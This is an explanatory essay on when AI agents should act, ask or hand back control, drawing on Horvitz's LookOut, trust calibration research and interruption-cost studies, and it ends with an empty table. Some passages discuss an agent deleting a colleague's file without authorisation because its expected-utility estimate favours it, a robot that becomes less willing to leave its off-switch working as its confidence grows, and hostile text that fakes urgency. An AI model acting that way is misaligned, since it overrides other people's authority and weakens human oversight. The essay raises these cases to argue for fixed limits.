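# When automated systems should interrupt, ask or hand back control, and how this affects user trust

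## What is mixed-initiative interaction, and how does trust differ from reliance?

In mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the system can take the next step, ask a question or take over. The term comes from research on dialogue with computers, and it now also fits agents, which are software systems that carry out a task in several steps on a user's behalf.

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a project team's shared folder. The agent removes some duplicate reports, then reaches a spreadsheet that looks like clutter because nobody has opened it for two years. But a colleague on another team created it, and it is unclear from the user's instruction whether the agent may delete it. The agent can delete the file, skip it, or stop and ask a person. A pause is any point at which an agent stops and waits for a person. How the user responds to a pause depends partly on trust, which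 is their attitude towards the agent, and can be seen in their reliance, which is what they then do.

### Where the idea came from

In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, Jiang and Arkin (2015) trace the first known use of "mixed-initiative" to 1970, when Carbonell applied it to a teaching program that held a dialogue with students. "Initiative" here means roughly the ability to direct what the group does, as in Ferguson and Allen (2007). They give the telephone menu as a counterexample because it controls the exchange so rigidly that the caller can hardly regard it as a partner.

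By the 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether software should take any initiative. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated the question at two conferences in early 1997, and a magazine printed excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects, acts in small reversible steps and sees the result at once. One of his demonstrations plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until someone decided on their treatment. Odd lines stood out, and clicking on them showed that the cases were drug busts from one county on one day, all with the same charge of narcotics possession. He thought it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate everything the eye picks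 up in a tenth of a second. His deeper concern was responsibility. He argued that people who can see and control what happens can answer for their decisions.

Maes argued that people delegate when they have too much to handle, as web users did. The web changed constantly and had no structure that could be drawn on a screen, its new users had little training, and the number of things to keep track of kept growing. Her software agents acted on a user's preferences, took initiative, kept running while the user did something else, and adapted as the user's interests changed. With one of them, Kasbah, a student could offer a second-hand CD at $12, set a floor of $9 and a limit of two months, and leave the haggling to the agent. Maes accepted that the student gives up some control this way, as a car owner does with a mechanic, but denied that delegation means giving up all of it. She required that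 users understand what the agent does and what its limits are, and that they never feel out of control.

Shneiderman and Maes ended up closer than the title of their debate suggests. Shneiderman said he might have written her last slide himself. He conceded "half a point" on adaptive software, provided that it adapts beneath an interface the user can predict, as a car engine does. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary, and attributed much of the disagreement to his working with trained professionals and orderly data while she worked with untrained users and the web. This seems right, though the shared folder doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is orderly enough to inspect file by file but too large for anyone to want to do so. In Kasbah, the CD seller's floor price settled in advance which offers the agent could accept. The instruction "tidy the folder"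 doesn't settle what should happen to the spreadsheet, so the user has to exercise some control while the work is under way.

Two years later, the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues. In her introduction, Marti Hearst suggested that this kind of interaction might be the missing link between artificial intelligence and interface design, because each party would contribute what it does best at the right time. In his essay, *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, Eric Horvitz sided with neither camp. His model for deciding when software should act weighs the costs and benefits of acting under uncertainty.

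James Allen, who had worked on dialogue and planning systems at the University of Rochester, supplied the taxonomy. He thought of the parties as a team whose roles nobody fixes beforehand: they negotiate them as the problem unfolds. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) sets out his four levels, which the folder can illustrate:

- Unsolicited reporting: one party volunteers critical information as it arises. The agent mentions that the disk is almost full.
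- Subdialogue initiation: one party opens a short side conversation to clear something up. The agent asks which of two "final" reports is the current one.
- Fixed subtask initiation: the system takes charge of a predefined part of the work, asks whatever that part requires, and then returns the initiative to the user. The agent runs the sorting of photographs from start to finish.
- Negotiated mixed initiative: the parties work out between them who should lead. The agent proposes to handle the duplicates if the user will go through the contracts.

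Researchers disagree about how much a system must do to count as mixed-initiative. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* says that even who holds the initiative at a given moment is contentious, and uses a modest definition in which the person may volunteer information out of turn. Jiang and Arkin use a much stricter one, in which each party must have the authority to seize the initiative from the other. They observe that many robot systems fail this test because only the human can intervene. The folder agent would fail it too, since it should not overrule its user. The looser definition is more useful for agents that stop and ask, because they mainly need to give up initiative at the right moment and to the right person.

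### Four kinds of pause

An older scheme sorts systems by how much they do alone. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank defined ten levels of automation in 1978, after studying remote-controlled underwater robots. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reprints the condensed version that most researchers know. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion, and at level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards.

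Johnson and colleagues think that designers have relied on this list too heavily. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their table for a single decisive step, and later researchers stretched it to cover whole activities. An agent has no single level, since it might delete duplicates at level 7 and handle the spreadsheet at level 5 within the same minute. The level is also not a reliable measure of how much power a system has. A system that only offers options seems to have little power, but it may already have made the real decision if it filtered the options and the person cannot see what it left out.

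For the question of when to stop, it is more useful to look at what the system is missing.

| Pause | What the system lacks | What it needs from the person | In the shared folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Knowledge of the goal | A statement of what the user wants | Does "tidy" mean sorting old files or removing them? |
| Confirmation | Assurance that a step is right | Approval or a check | Forty apparent duplicates, listed before deletion |
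| Handback | Ability to do the task | Someone to take the task over | A damaged archive that the agent cannot open |
| Escalation | Authority to decide | A decision from someone entitled to make it | The colleague's spreadsheet |

In driving, a handback goes by the name of takeover request.

The agent should escalate the decision about the spreadsheet to someone with the authority to make it. Confirmation from the user isn't enough. If the agent puts the spreadsheet on its list of forty-one files and the user approves, the user may have no more right to delete the file than the agent had, and the agent never asked the person who could decide. Clarification also fails, because the agent can know that the user wants every old file gone and still lack permission to delete this one.

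In practice, a pause is often a mixture of more than one kind, and some messages don't require a pause. Johnson and colleagues point to the progress reports, warnings and observations that good teammates offer each other even when the task could continue without them. For example, the agent could leave the spreadsheet alone, tell the user why, and continue with the rest of the task.

When the agent does stop, the handoff itself can go wrong. Jiang and Arkin describe handoffs as a point of vulnerability for teams and take their examples from hospitals. In one case in Florida, miscommunication during a patient's handoff led surgeons to amputate the wrong leg. Similarly, if a prompt shows only a file name and a delete button, the user has to decide without the most important fact, which is whose file it is.

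### Trust as an attitude

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. The definition includes vulnerability because a user with nothing at stake has no need for trust.

Lee and See's review covered several competing definitions of trust. Some researchers had described it as an expectation. The most widely used definition at the time, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, was a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. Others defined trust as the resulting behaviour or state of risk. Lee and See organise these definitions using a sequence from Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this sequence,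 trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. The distinction is useful in practice because workload and self-confidence also change what people do with automation, and a researcher who defines trust as the behaviour can't separate those influences from trust.

Trust rests on three kinds of information. Performance is what the automation does, including its record, reliability and competence at the task. Process is how it does it, including whether its methods suit the situation and whether the user can understand them. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the person is using it as they intended. A user might trust the folder agent because it has tidied twenty folders without losing anything (performance), because it moves files to an archive before deleting them (process), or because its makers designed it for shared folders (purpose).

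A single pause can improve a user's view of an agent's process while worsening their view of its performance. The question about the spreadsheet shows that the agent checks ownership before it deletes, which is a sign of a good process. But a user who wanted the job finished by lunch may see the question as weak performance. We can't predict from the definition alone which judgment will prevail.

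Lee and See also report that trust with several bases tends to be stable, while trust with only one tends to be fragile. They add that understanding someone's motives protects trust better than knowing that they have been reliable. These findings come from research on relationships between people. They may also apply to software, but that is an inference.

### Reliance as behaviour

Two people use the folder agent. The first doesn't trust it much, but she has three thousand files, a deadline this afternoon and a full backup from last night. She lets it run because checking every deletion would take all day, and she could restore a lost file in a minute. The second trusts the agent a good deal, having watched it tidy twenty folders without a mistake. But this folder holds other people's contracts, and he will have to explain any that vanish, so he reads every line before he approves it. Someone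 who looked only at their behaviour would wrongly conclude that the first user trusts the agent more.

Lee and See describe the same gap among operators of machinery, who may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. They also cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, and those with low scores detected 18.7%. Lee and See call this result unexpected and suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using. One condition of one experiment is weak evidence for that suggestion, but it is a good reason not to assume that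 people who say they trust a system have stopped watching it.

Questionnaires about trust therefore can't show whether users rely on an agent sensibly. To learn that, a researcher has to observe what users do, such as whether they open a file before approving its deletion and how they respond when the agent is wrong. Reliance also comes in degrees, and users can rely on an agent that pauses in two ways, by accepting what it proposes at a pause and by leaving it alone between pauses. Researchers who study alarms similarly distinguish compliance, which is responding to a signal, from reliance on silence, which is taking the absence of a signal to mean that all is well.

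### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how dependable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short. They also define two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes, so a user who trusts a mediocre agent about as much as an excellent one has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole.

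For agents, specificity may matter most. Suppose the folder agent identifies duplicates correctly 99 times in 100 but judges ownership correctly only 7 times in 10. Most of the files are duplicates, so a user who thinks the agent is "nearly always right" is well calibrated overall but badly overtrusts it on the spreadsheet. A better-informed user would leave the duplicates unchecked and check anything with another person's name on it. An agent that paused mainly over ownership would give its user a hint that those judgments are less reliable.

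The corresponding terms for behaviour come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished four ways people interact with automation, including use, misuse and disuse. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that monitoring fails or decisions become biased. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, and they name false alarms as a common cause. Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

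Overtrust can lead to misuse and distrust to disuse, but they don't always. The user with the deadline distrusts the agent but still relies on it heavily, which may be sensible because she has a backup.

Parasuraman and Riley's fourth term, abuse, applies to designers and managers. It means automating functions without regard for the consequences for human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. They argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. An agent that does all the sorting itself and leaves its user only long lists to approve is an example. If the user then approves the deletion of the spreadsheet without reading the list, she has relied on the agent too much, but the designers who gave her that role are partly responsible.

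## When should a system act, ask or do nothing?

The folder agent could delete every doubtful file, ask about each one or leave them all alone. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz proposed that software could make such choices by estimating how likely the user is to want an action, assigning a value to each possible outcome and taking the option with the best average result. Much recent work on AI agents refines this calculation, though some researchers argue that certain decisions shouldn't be made this way.

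### LookOut, a scheduling assistant

Horvitz tried out his ideas in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut read the subject and text of a message, identified the date and time of any meeting the sender proposed, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct or save. It could work out that "tomorrow" in a message sent yesterday means today.

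A user could start LookOut by clicking an icon. Deciding when it should start by itself was harder, since a message that mentions Friday may not call for an appointment. Horvitz trained a text classifier, a program that learns to sort texts from labelled examples, on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. For each message the user opened, the classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule something. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in between, and opened the calendar with the appointment filled in if it was high. In one mode, an animated character asked aloud and listened for replies such as "yeah" or "go away".

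Five of Horvitz's twelve design principles directly concern interruption. A system should allow for uncertainty about what the user wants. It should take account of the user's attention and consider delaying an offer until it will distract less. It should choose actions by weighing their expected benefits and drawbacks, and use dialogue to settle the key uncertainties, while taking into account the burden of bothering someone needlessly. It should also limit the harm done by wrong guesses. LookOut's animated character followed this last principle by making an apologetic gesture and disappearing if the user didn't answer. How long it waited depended on the probability that the user wanted help, and it waited longer if the user said "hmmm".

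Another principle is to do less but do it correctly, which lets a system avoid some questions. When LookOut couldn't identify a day and time, it showed the user the whole week. A folder agent could similarly move doubtful files to an archive, where the user can still find them. This will often be better than either deleting or asking, but a designer who considers only acting, asking and doing nothing may overlook it.

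### The model and its two thresholds

Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the user has a particular goal. For LookOut, the goal was to schedule something or look at the calendar, and the evidence was the text of the message. The software can act, do nothing or ask, and the user either has the goal or doesn't, which makes six possible outcomes. Each has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user, which Horvitz put on a scale from 0 to 1.

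The expected utility (EU) of an option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(nothing) = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

EU(ask) = p × u(ask, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(ask, unwanted)

Here "wanted" means that the user has the goal, so u(nothing, wanted) is the value of doing nothing when the user would have liked help.

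The expected value of each option is a straight line when plotted against p, the probability that the user wants the action. The line for acting rises with p, and the line for doing nothing falls. The line for asking is usually flatter, because a needless question does less harm than a needless action, but asking first is worse than simply acting when the user does want the action. The best option at any p is the one with the highest line. If asking is ever the best option, it is best between two thresholds, with doing nothing better below them and acting better above.

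To find the lower threshold, set EU(nothing) equal to EU(ask) and solve for p:

lower = [u(nothing, unwanted) − u(ask, unwanted)] ÷ [u(nothing, unwanted) − u(ask, unwanted) + u(ask, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted)]

Setting EU(ask) equal to EU(act) gives the upper one:

upper = [u(ask, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted)] ÷ [u(ask, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted) + u(act, wanted) − u(ask, wanted)]

The upper threshold is how sure the software must be that the user wants an action before it acts without asking. It depends on how much damage asking would prevent if the user didn't want the action, compared with how much time and patience asking would waste if the user did. The greater the damage relative to the waste, the surer the software has to be.

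### A worked example

In this illustrative example, acting is worth 1 if the user wants the action and 0 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0 if the user wants the action and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.8 if the user wants it and 0.7 if not. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utilities are EU(act) = p, EU(nothing) = 1 − p and EU(ask) = 0.7 + 0.1p. The software should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.3 ÷ 1.1 = 0.27, act when p is above 0.7 ÷ 0.9 = 0.78, and ask in between. For a message with p = 0.6, acting is worth 0.6, doing nothing 0.4 and asking 0.76, so the software should ask.

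If LookOut sent an acceptance to a client instead of drafting an appointment, and an unwanted acceptance had a utility of −5, the upper threshold would rise to 5.7 ÷ 5.9 = 0.97. The lower threshold would stay at 0.27, because it doesn't depend on the value of acting. (A utility of −5 is outside Horvitz's scale, but the choice of scale doesn't matter because the thresholds depend only on ratios between differences in utility.)

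Next, suppose that the user is busy, so that asking is worth only 0.5 if they want the action and 0.4 if they don't.

| | Unwanted action is worth 0 | Unwanted action is worth −5 |
|---|---|---|
| User is free | Ask from p = 0.27 to 0.78 | Ask from p = 0.27 to 0.97 |
| User is busy | Never ask; act above p = 0.50 | Ask from p = 0.55 to 0.92 |

When the action is harmless and the user is busy, asking is not the best choice at any probability. At p = 0.5, acting and doing nothing are each worth 0.5, and asking is worth 0.45. When the action is harmful, asking is again the best choice over a wide range of probabilities, even though the user is just as busy.

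Asking is justified only when the system is uncertain and a wrong action would do enough harm. Whether to ask also depends on how busy the user is. At p = 0.4, LookOut should ask a free user about drafting an appointment but leave a busy one alone. At p = 0.7, it should still ask the free user but draft the appointment for the busy one without asking, because an unwanted draft does the busy user very little harm in this example. The harm may be greater in practice, since Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm the deeper a user is in another task. With the example's other numbers unchanged, asking the busy user becomes the best choice at some values of p once an unwanted action is worth less than −0.2.

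These are claims about what would serve the user. A user might still resent a well-justified question, or trust the software less for asking it, and Horvitz does not report testing either possibility.

In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of agents that offer help unprompted, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) prove that with any number of options whose value changes in a straight line with p, the best choice can change only where two lines cross. An option whose line is never the highest can be ruled out, as asking was for the busy user. They also warn against using one fixed threshold on p, because two offers can be equally likely to meet a need but differ in quality or risk, so a threshold that suits one may be wrong for the other.

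### How LookOut learned when to make an offer

An offer can be welcome and still come too early, while the user is reading the message. To find a better moment, Horvitz logged how long several users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling tools themselves. The delay increased with message length in a rough S-curve, changing little among very short messages, rising through the middle range and then levelling off. In the data Horvitz plots from one user, the delays are all within ten seconds.

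LookOut came with a default delay based on these studies. It could also learn a delay for each user by recording the length of each message and the time until the user turned to scheduling, then fitting a line made of straight segments to these data. Users could instead set a fixed delay. Horvitz writes that a designer can combine timing with the model either by making the utilities change with time or by leaving them alone and holding back any offer until the user is likely to be ready.

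This was a clever measure because users revealed when they were ready just by doing their work. But it covers only the messages that led someone to open the calendar, so it can't show when a user would have welcomed an offer about a message that they read and then forgot. Tang and colleagues call the general form of this problem selective feedback. A system can record a rejection after a poor suggestion, but when it offers nothing, it can't record whether the user needed help. LookOut partly avoided this because it saved a message as relevant whenever the user opened the calendar within a set time, even when LookOut had offered nothing.

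### Are the probabilities and utilities good enough?

The thresholds are reliable only if p is accurate. Half of LookOut's training messages were relevant to scheduling, which is unlikely to be true of a real inbox, and Horvitz doesn't mention correcting for the difference. Without a correction, if only one message in ten is relevant, a message that the classifier puts at 0.9 has a true probability of 0.5. In the first version of the example, LookOut would then act when it should ask.

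The utilities are harder to check, since an inbox contains no evidence that a needless question lowers utility by 0.3. LookOut had default values that users could change, and experiments on interruption can supply some of the figures. But an AI agent does many kinds of task, and nobody can set six utilities by hand for each.

Horvitz simply assigns a value to asking, but this value can be calculated from what the software would do with the answer. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have an agent built on a language model do this. The agent estimates how well it can expect to do if it commits now, and how well it could do after hearing each possible answer to a question. It averages the second set of estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the first estimate to get the value of information. It asks only if this value exceeds the question's burden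 on the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar rule to an assistant called REVOIR, which samples several candidate questions and actions to estimate both sides of the comparison.

If the user in the example always answers truthfully, the software can do the right thing after asking, which is worth 1. At p = 0.95, with an unwanted action worth 0, acting without asking is worth 0.95 on average, so the question is worth 0.05. If an unwanted action is worth −5 instead, acting without asking is worth only 0.70, and the question is worth 0.30. If asking subtracts 0.2, the agent should ask in the second case but not in the first. A rule to ask only when confidence is below 90% would skip the question both times, because confidence is 95% in both cases. If no answer would change what the agent does, the question has no value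 as information, though Tang and colleagues allow that asking it might still be polite.

Dong and colleagues tested their rule on a guessing game with two levels of stakes. In the low-stakes version, worth 1, the system had to name an animal from a set of 100. In the high-stakes version, worth 10, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients. They also tested the rule on a flight-choice task and a shopping task. It matched or beat the best competing method in 18 of 20 conditions. This is a strong result because they had tuned the competing confidence thresholds separately for each condition, while their rule needed no tuning.

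In the guessing game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, the rule beat its best competitor by 5.01 to 3.65 when the penalty per question was 0.05, but lost by 1.38 to 2.28 when the penalty was 0.10. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked anything scored 0. If the agent's estimates were accurate, the rule should do worse than never asking only by chance, because it permits a question only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. The most likely explanation is that the agent overestimated how much its questions would help.

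Dong and colleagues checked the agents' probabilities and found them reasonable for animals but less so for diseases. This is a problem because wrong probabilities do the most damage when the stakes are high. They also set the penalty for asking a question themselves and applied the same penalty to every question, so a tenth question counted no more against the agent than the first. They call this a first approximation and leave improvements to user research.

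### Beyond one decision at a time

Horvitz's equations compare three things that LookOut could do now. They leave out waiting to learn more, unless the designer builds it into the utilities. Tang and colleagues include it by counting the option to observe further and speak later as part of the value of silence. For instance, before the folder agent asks about an old report, it could read the rest of the folder and perhaps find a note that lists the files to keep. Even a question worth asking now can be better asked later. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) observes that several recent frameworks imply that the value of a clarification depends on when in the task it comes.

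A series of questions can be too much for a user even when each one passes the test. Tang and colleagues therefore set a budget for interruptions over the whole run. The budget adds a penalty to each question, which economists call a shadow price, to reflect what else the agent could do with that part of the user's patience. The calculation also changes when several tasks depend on the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that an agent that searches for missing information itself leaves the person free to help with other tasks, and that an agent that asks can often keep working until the answer comes.

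*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (João Dias Ferreira, 2026) sets out a theory of governed proactive agency for assistants that run all day without a specific task. Such an agent takes the initiative within limits that someone has set. It holds standing commitments, such as looking after its user's deadlines. Each commitment has a level of readiness that grows as the situation calls for it, and the agent takes the matter up only when readiness passes a threshold. The threshold rises when an interruption would be very disruptive or the matter is risky, sensitive or uncertain, and falls when the matter is urgent or inaction would do harm. Once readiness passes the threshold, the agent decides whether to act, ask, wait or leave things alone.

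In one of Ferreira's examples, the agent hears its user promise a colleague a revised report by Friday. It sees that Friday is full, reserves time earlier in the week and drafts an outline. The user is still talking, so it waits until the next natural break to ask for confirmation. It doesn't send the report, because its rules forbid sending anything without the user's confirmation.

Ferreira takes the treatment of timing from Horvitz and adds authority that lasts across sessions, a wider choice of behaviour and rules about what the agent may do. But Ferreira reports no experiments and leaves the formulas for readiness and the threshold it must meet to whoever builds the agent, so the theory gives no testable thresholds.

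It also conflicts with Horvitz's model, in which uncertainty is a reason to ask. In Ferreira's scheme, uncertainty raises the bar that a matter must pass before the agent considers asking, so an unsure agent might stay silent when a question would help most. A builder could offset this in the formula for readiness. The folder agent would avoid this problem because a direct instruction bypasses the bar.

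### Should some limits be fixed?

The model also leaves out the interests of anyone but the user, such as the colleague with the spreadsheet. Suppose the user has made it clear that every old file should go. Then p is close to 1, and under the model the agent should delete the spreadsheet even if an unwanted deletion is worth −5, because "unwanted" means only unwanted by the user.

A natural fix is to penalize the agent for acting without permission. Suppose deleting the file is worth 1, asking the colleague first is worth 0.8, and a deletion the colleague would have refused carries a penalty of 5. If there is a 3% chance that the colleague would refuse, the expected penalty is 0.15. Deleting is then worth 0.85, so the agent deletes the file without asking. A larger penalty would make the agent ask at lower chances of refusal, but with any finite penalty it would still delete without asking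 when the chance is small enough.

Tang and colleagues conclude that no benefit, however large, can make up for a lack of authorisation. In their framework, the agent consults a ledger that records what someone has authorised, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified act of consent or withdrawal changes the ledger. The agent may estimate whether the person would agree, but the estimate doesn't count as consent. It first rules out every action the ledger doesn't permit, then calculates which of the remaining actions is best. A fixed limit need not stop the work, because an agent that isn't allowed to delete something, for example, may still be allowed to ask for permission.

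Ferreira's agent likewise picks the best of the permitted behaviours, even if a forbidden one would score higher. He wants the record of what the user has authorised to stay separate from the agent's reward function, the formula that scores its results. Otherwise the agent can trade the limits away or gradually unlearn them. In his scheme an agent may learn to work better within its hard limits, but only a person's explicit approval can change them. He also warns that hostile text can make a matter look urgent, which lowers the bar for taking it up. The same text could distort any cost the agent estimates, but it can't alter a permission that the agent has no power to change.

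The core of the decision theorist's reply is in Horvitz's paper. LookOut's users could set the two thresholds directly, without giving any utilities, and Horvitz remarked that such thresholds "imply a deeper implicitly assumed expected-utility model". By the same reasoning, a ban implies that no benefit could ever justify breaking it. Yet most people would want a spreadsheet deleted at once if it were exposing customers' bank details through a public link while its owner was on a flight. Whoever writes an exception for such cases has to decide how bad things must be before it applies, which means weighing the rule against the harm.

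The reply is stronger when harms are uncertain. Besides unauthorised actions, Tang and colleagues rule out actions whose chance of causing a severe loss exceeds a cut-off. They use a cut-off because almost any action carries some risk. But someone has to choose it by weighing safety against usefulness, which is the kind of trade-off a fixed limit was meant to avoid.

Decision theorists can also appeal to the Off-Switch Game, a model Ferreira discusses, in which a robot is unsure what a person wants and treats the person's decision to switch it off as evidence. The robot's own calculation can then give it a reason to leave the switch working, without a rule that requires it to defer. But that reason weakens as the robot becomes surer of its own judgment, and people most need the switch when a robot is confident and wrong.

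Fixed limits reflect judgments about trade-offs, as the decision theorist says, but a designer can make those judgments in advance when a rule is likely to do better than the agent's own estimates in each case. Dong and colleagues' results at high question costs are a reason to expect that a rule sometimes will. Their agent apparently misjudged the value of its questions, and the only harm was that it asked too many. The same kind of mistake about permission could destroy a colleague's work.

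Permission also differs from most inputs to the calculation because the agent can look it up. The agent has to guess what "tidy" means and how busy the user is, but it can check a record to see whether the colleague agreed. This favours treating authorisation as a fixed limit and weighing interruptions against their benefits, with severe risks handled somewhere in between. The leaking bank details are a hard case for this arrangement only if nobody else can act, because an agent that can reach an administrator with emergency powers doesn't need to break the rule.

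## What does an interruption cost the person?

The interruption cost is the time, errors and strain that a request causes a person who was doing something else. The worked example for LookOut assumed a figure for this cost, but experiments have measured part of it, often as the resumption lag. This is the time between the end of an interruption and the first step back in the original task.

Suppose the user of the folder agent is filling in a travel budget when the agent asks about the spreadsheet. She answers in half a minute, but when she returns to the budget, she can't remember which figure she was about to enter.

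### Why it is hard to resume a task

Some computer models of the mind kept goals in a stack, like a pile of plates with the newest on top. Finishing one goal uncovered the one beneath it. *Interrupting Problem Solving* points out that if people's memory worked this way, they could retrieve a suspended goal instantly and without error. They would then lose only the time the interruption took.

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argue that goals are ordinary memories, which fade and get in each other's way. In their model, every goal has a level of activation. When a person asks herself "What was I doing?", memory returns whichever goal is most active at that moment. The activation of a goal depends on how often she has retrieved it and how old it is:

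activation = ln(n ÷ √T)

Here n is the number of times she has retrieved the goal and T is the time since she formed it. While she concentrates on a new goal, she can retrieve it about ten times a second, so n grows quickly. Once she turns to something else, n almost stops growing while T continues to increase, so activation falls.

Suppose she spends two seconds memorizing the goal "enter the train fares", then 30 seconds on the agent's question. The goal is now 32 seconds old instead of 2, so its activation has fallen by ln √16, or 1.39. If she has just spent two seconds forming another goal, such as finding out who owns the spreadsheet, that goal is 1.39 more active than the original goal.

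In the model, a cue has to bring the old goal back to mind ahead of newer ones. A cue is anything she notices that she has come to associate with the goal. The half-filled row of the budget could be one, but only if she noticed it while she still had the goal in mind, because otherwise she would not associate the two.

The equation predicts that longer interruptions do more harm, but that the first seconds do the most. Activation drops by 0.69 each time the goal's age quadruples, so in the example the first 6 seconds away do as much damage as the next 24. To test the effect of length, Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people during simple Tower of London problems, a type of planning puzzle. The longer people had suspended a goal, the longer they took to retrieve it, as the model predicts. They also took longer after a more complex interruption, so Hodgetts and Jones suggested that processing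 limits may matter as much as the passage of time. If so, asking the user to work out who owns a file will disrupt her more than a simple yes-or-no question, even if she answers both equally fast.

A second prediction is that a short gap between an alert and the interruption itself should help the person resume, because she has to link her goal to a cue before the interruption takes her attention away. The time between a phone ringing and her answering it is one such gap. Altmann and Trafton call it the interruption lag, and they estimate that encoding a goal takes a second or two.

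The model also gives a reason to interrupt at a breakpoint, a moment between two parts of a task when the user has little to remember. Halfway through copying a fare, she has to remember the number and where it goes. Once she has entered it, she can forget both, and the next empty row may be enough to remind her what to do next.

People tend to forget a last step that comes after the main goal is complete, such as replacing the cap after filling a car with petrol. Altmann and Trafton explain that the main goal reminds people of the last step only while that goal is still active. The moment when the work is finished may therefore be a bad time to interrupt if the user hasn't yet saved the file, even though it looks like an ideal breakpoint.

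Altmann and Trafton fitted their model to data from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs. Nobody interrupted them from outside during the puzzle, so separate experiments were needed to test the model's predictions about interruptions.

### Does a warning help?

Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, gave 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory a planning game in which they equipped tanks with fuel and munitions for attacks on three targets. Over three 20-minute sessions, the software interrupted each player 30 times. Each time, the player spent about half a minute classifying aircraft and missile sites on a radar-like display as hostile or neutral. Eight players first saw a small window showing a pair of eyes, then the game froze for 8 seconds before the radar task appeared. The other nine went straight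 to the radar task.

The players talked aloud as they played, so the researchers could hear whether they prepared to return to the task. Players who were warned did so for an average of 13.5 of the 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for players who were not. Most of these remarks were about what to do next. One player, for example, planned to adjust a tank's munitions "when I come back". In 79% of the remarks, the player referred to something visible on the screen, which fits the idea that people attach their goals to cues around them.

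In the first session, the warning helped players resume about 4 seconds sooner. It made no reliable difference in the second or third session, because players without a warning had learned to resume faster. Even in the third session, the average player took slightly over a second longer to make the first move after an interruption than to make an ordinary move.

An eight-second warning that freezes the user's work takes more time than the four seconds it saves. Trafton and colleagues suggest that a warning of one or two seconds should work equally well, though they didn't test one. An agent can do better by showing a small marker that a question is waiting and letting the user finish her sentence.

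The experiment also made resuming harder than usual. After each interruption, the software moved the mouse pointer to a corner and deactivated every window so that players couldn't use either to mark their place. This suggests that an agent's prompt should return the user to the same spot and leave her work visible, since a dialog box that covers the budget hides the cues she needs to resume.

### Breakpoints

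In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) showed 25 people videos of someone working at a computer and asked them to mark where one step ended and the next began. The researchers used these marks to predict the best and worst moments to interrupt. Sixteen other people then edited text, summarised video clips and searched for publications on the web. News stories occasionally filled the screen, and participants had to match each one with a headline.

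In Adamczyk and Bailey's results, annoyance was 56% higher and frustration 49% higher when interruptions came at the predicted worst moments rather than the predicted best ones. (Their introduction calls the 56% a reduction from worst to best, which would be a much larger gap.) People also rated the software as more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the predicted best moments. But timing had no significant effect on how long they took to finish the task or return to it.

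Most software interrupts at moments that are arbitrary from the user's point of view, so comparing the best moments with random ones matters more for design than comparing them with the worst. The evidence for a difference between the best and random moments was weaker, because only the difference in time pressure was statistically reliable.

Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, used mental effort to choose when to interrupt people. In earlier work, they had measured people's pupils, which widen with mental effort, during several computer tasks. They then interrupted 12 people at the boundaries between steps where effort was lowest and highest, and at random moments. In one task, people looked up distances and fares for two routes on a map and typed them into a table. The highest-effort boundary was between recalling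 a figure and typing it, and the lowest was after the second route was complete, before the person chose between the two.

| Moment of interruption | Time to resume | Annoyance | Respect for the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
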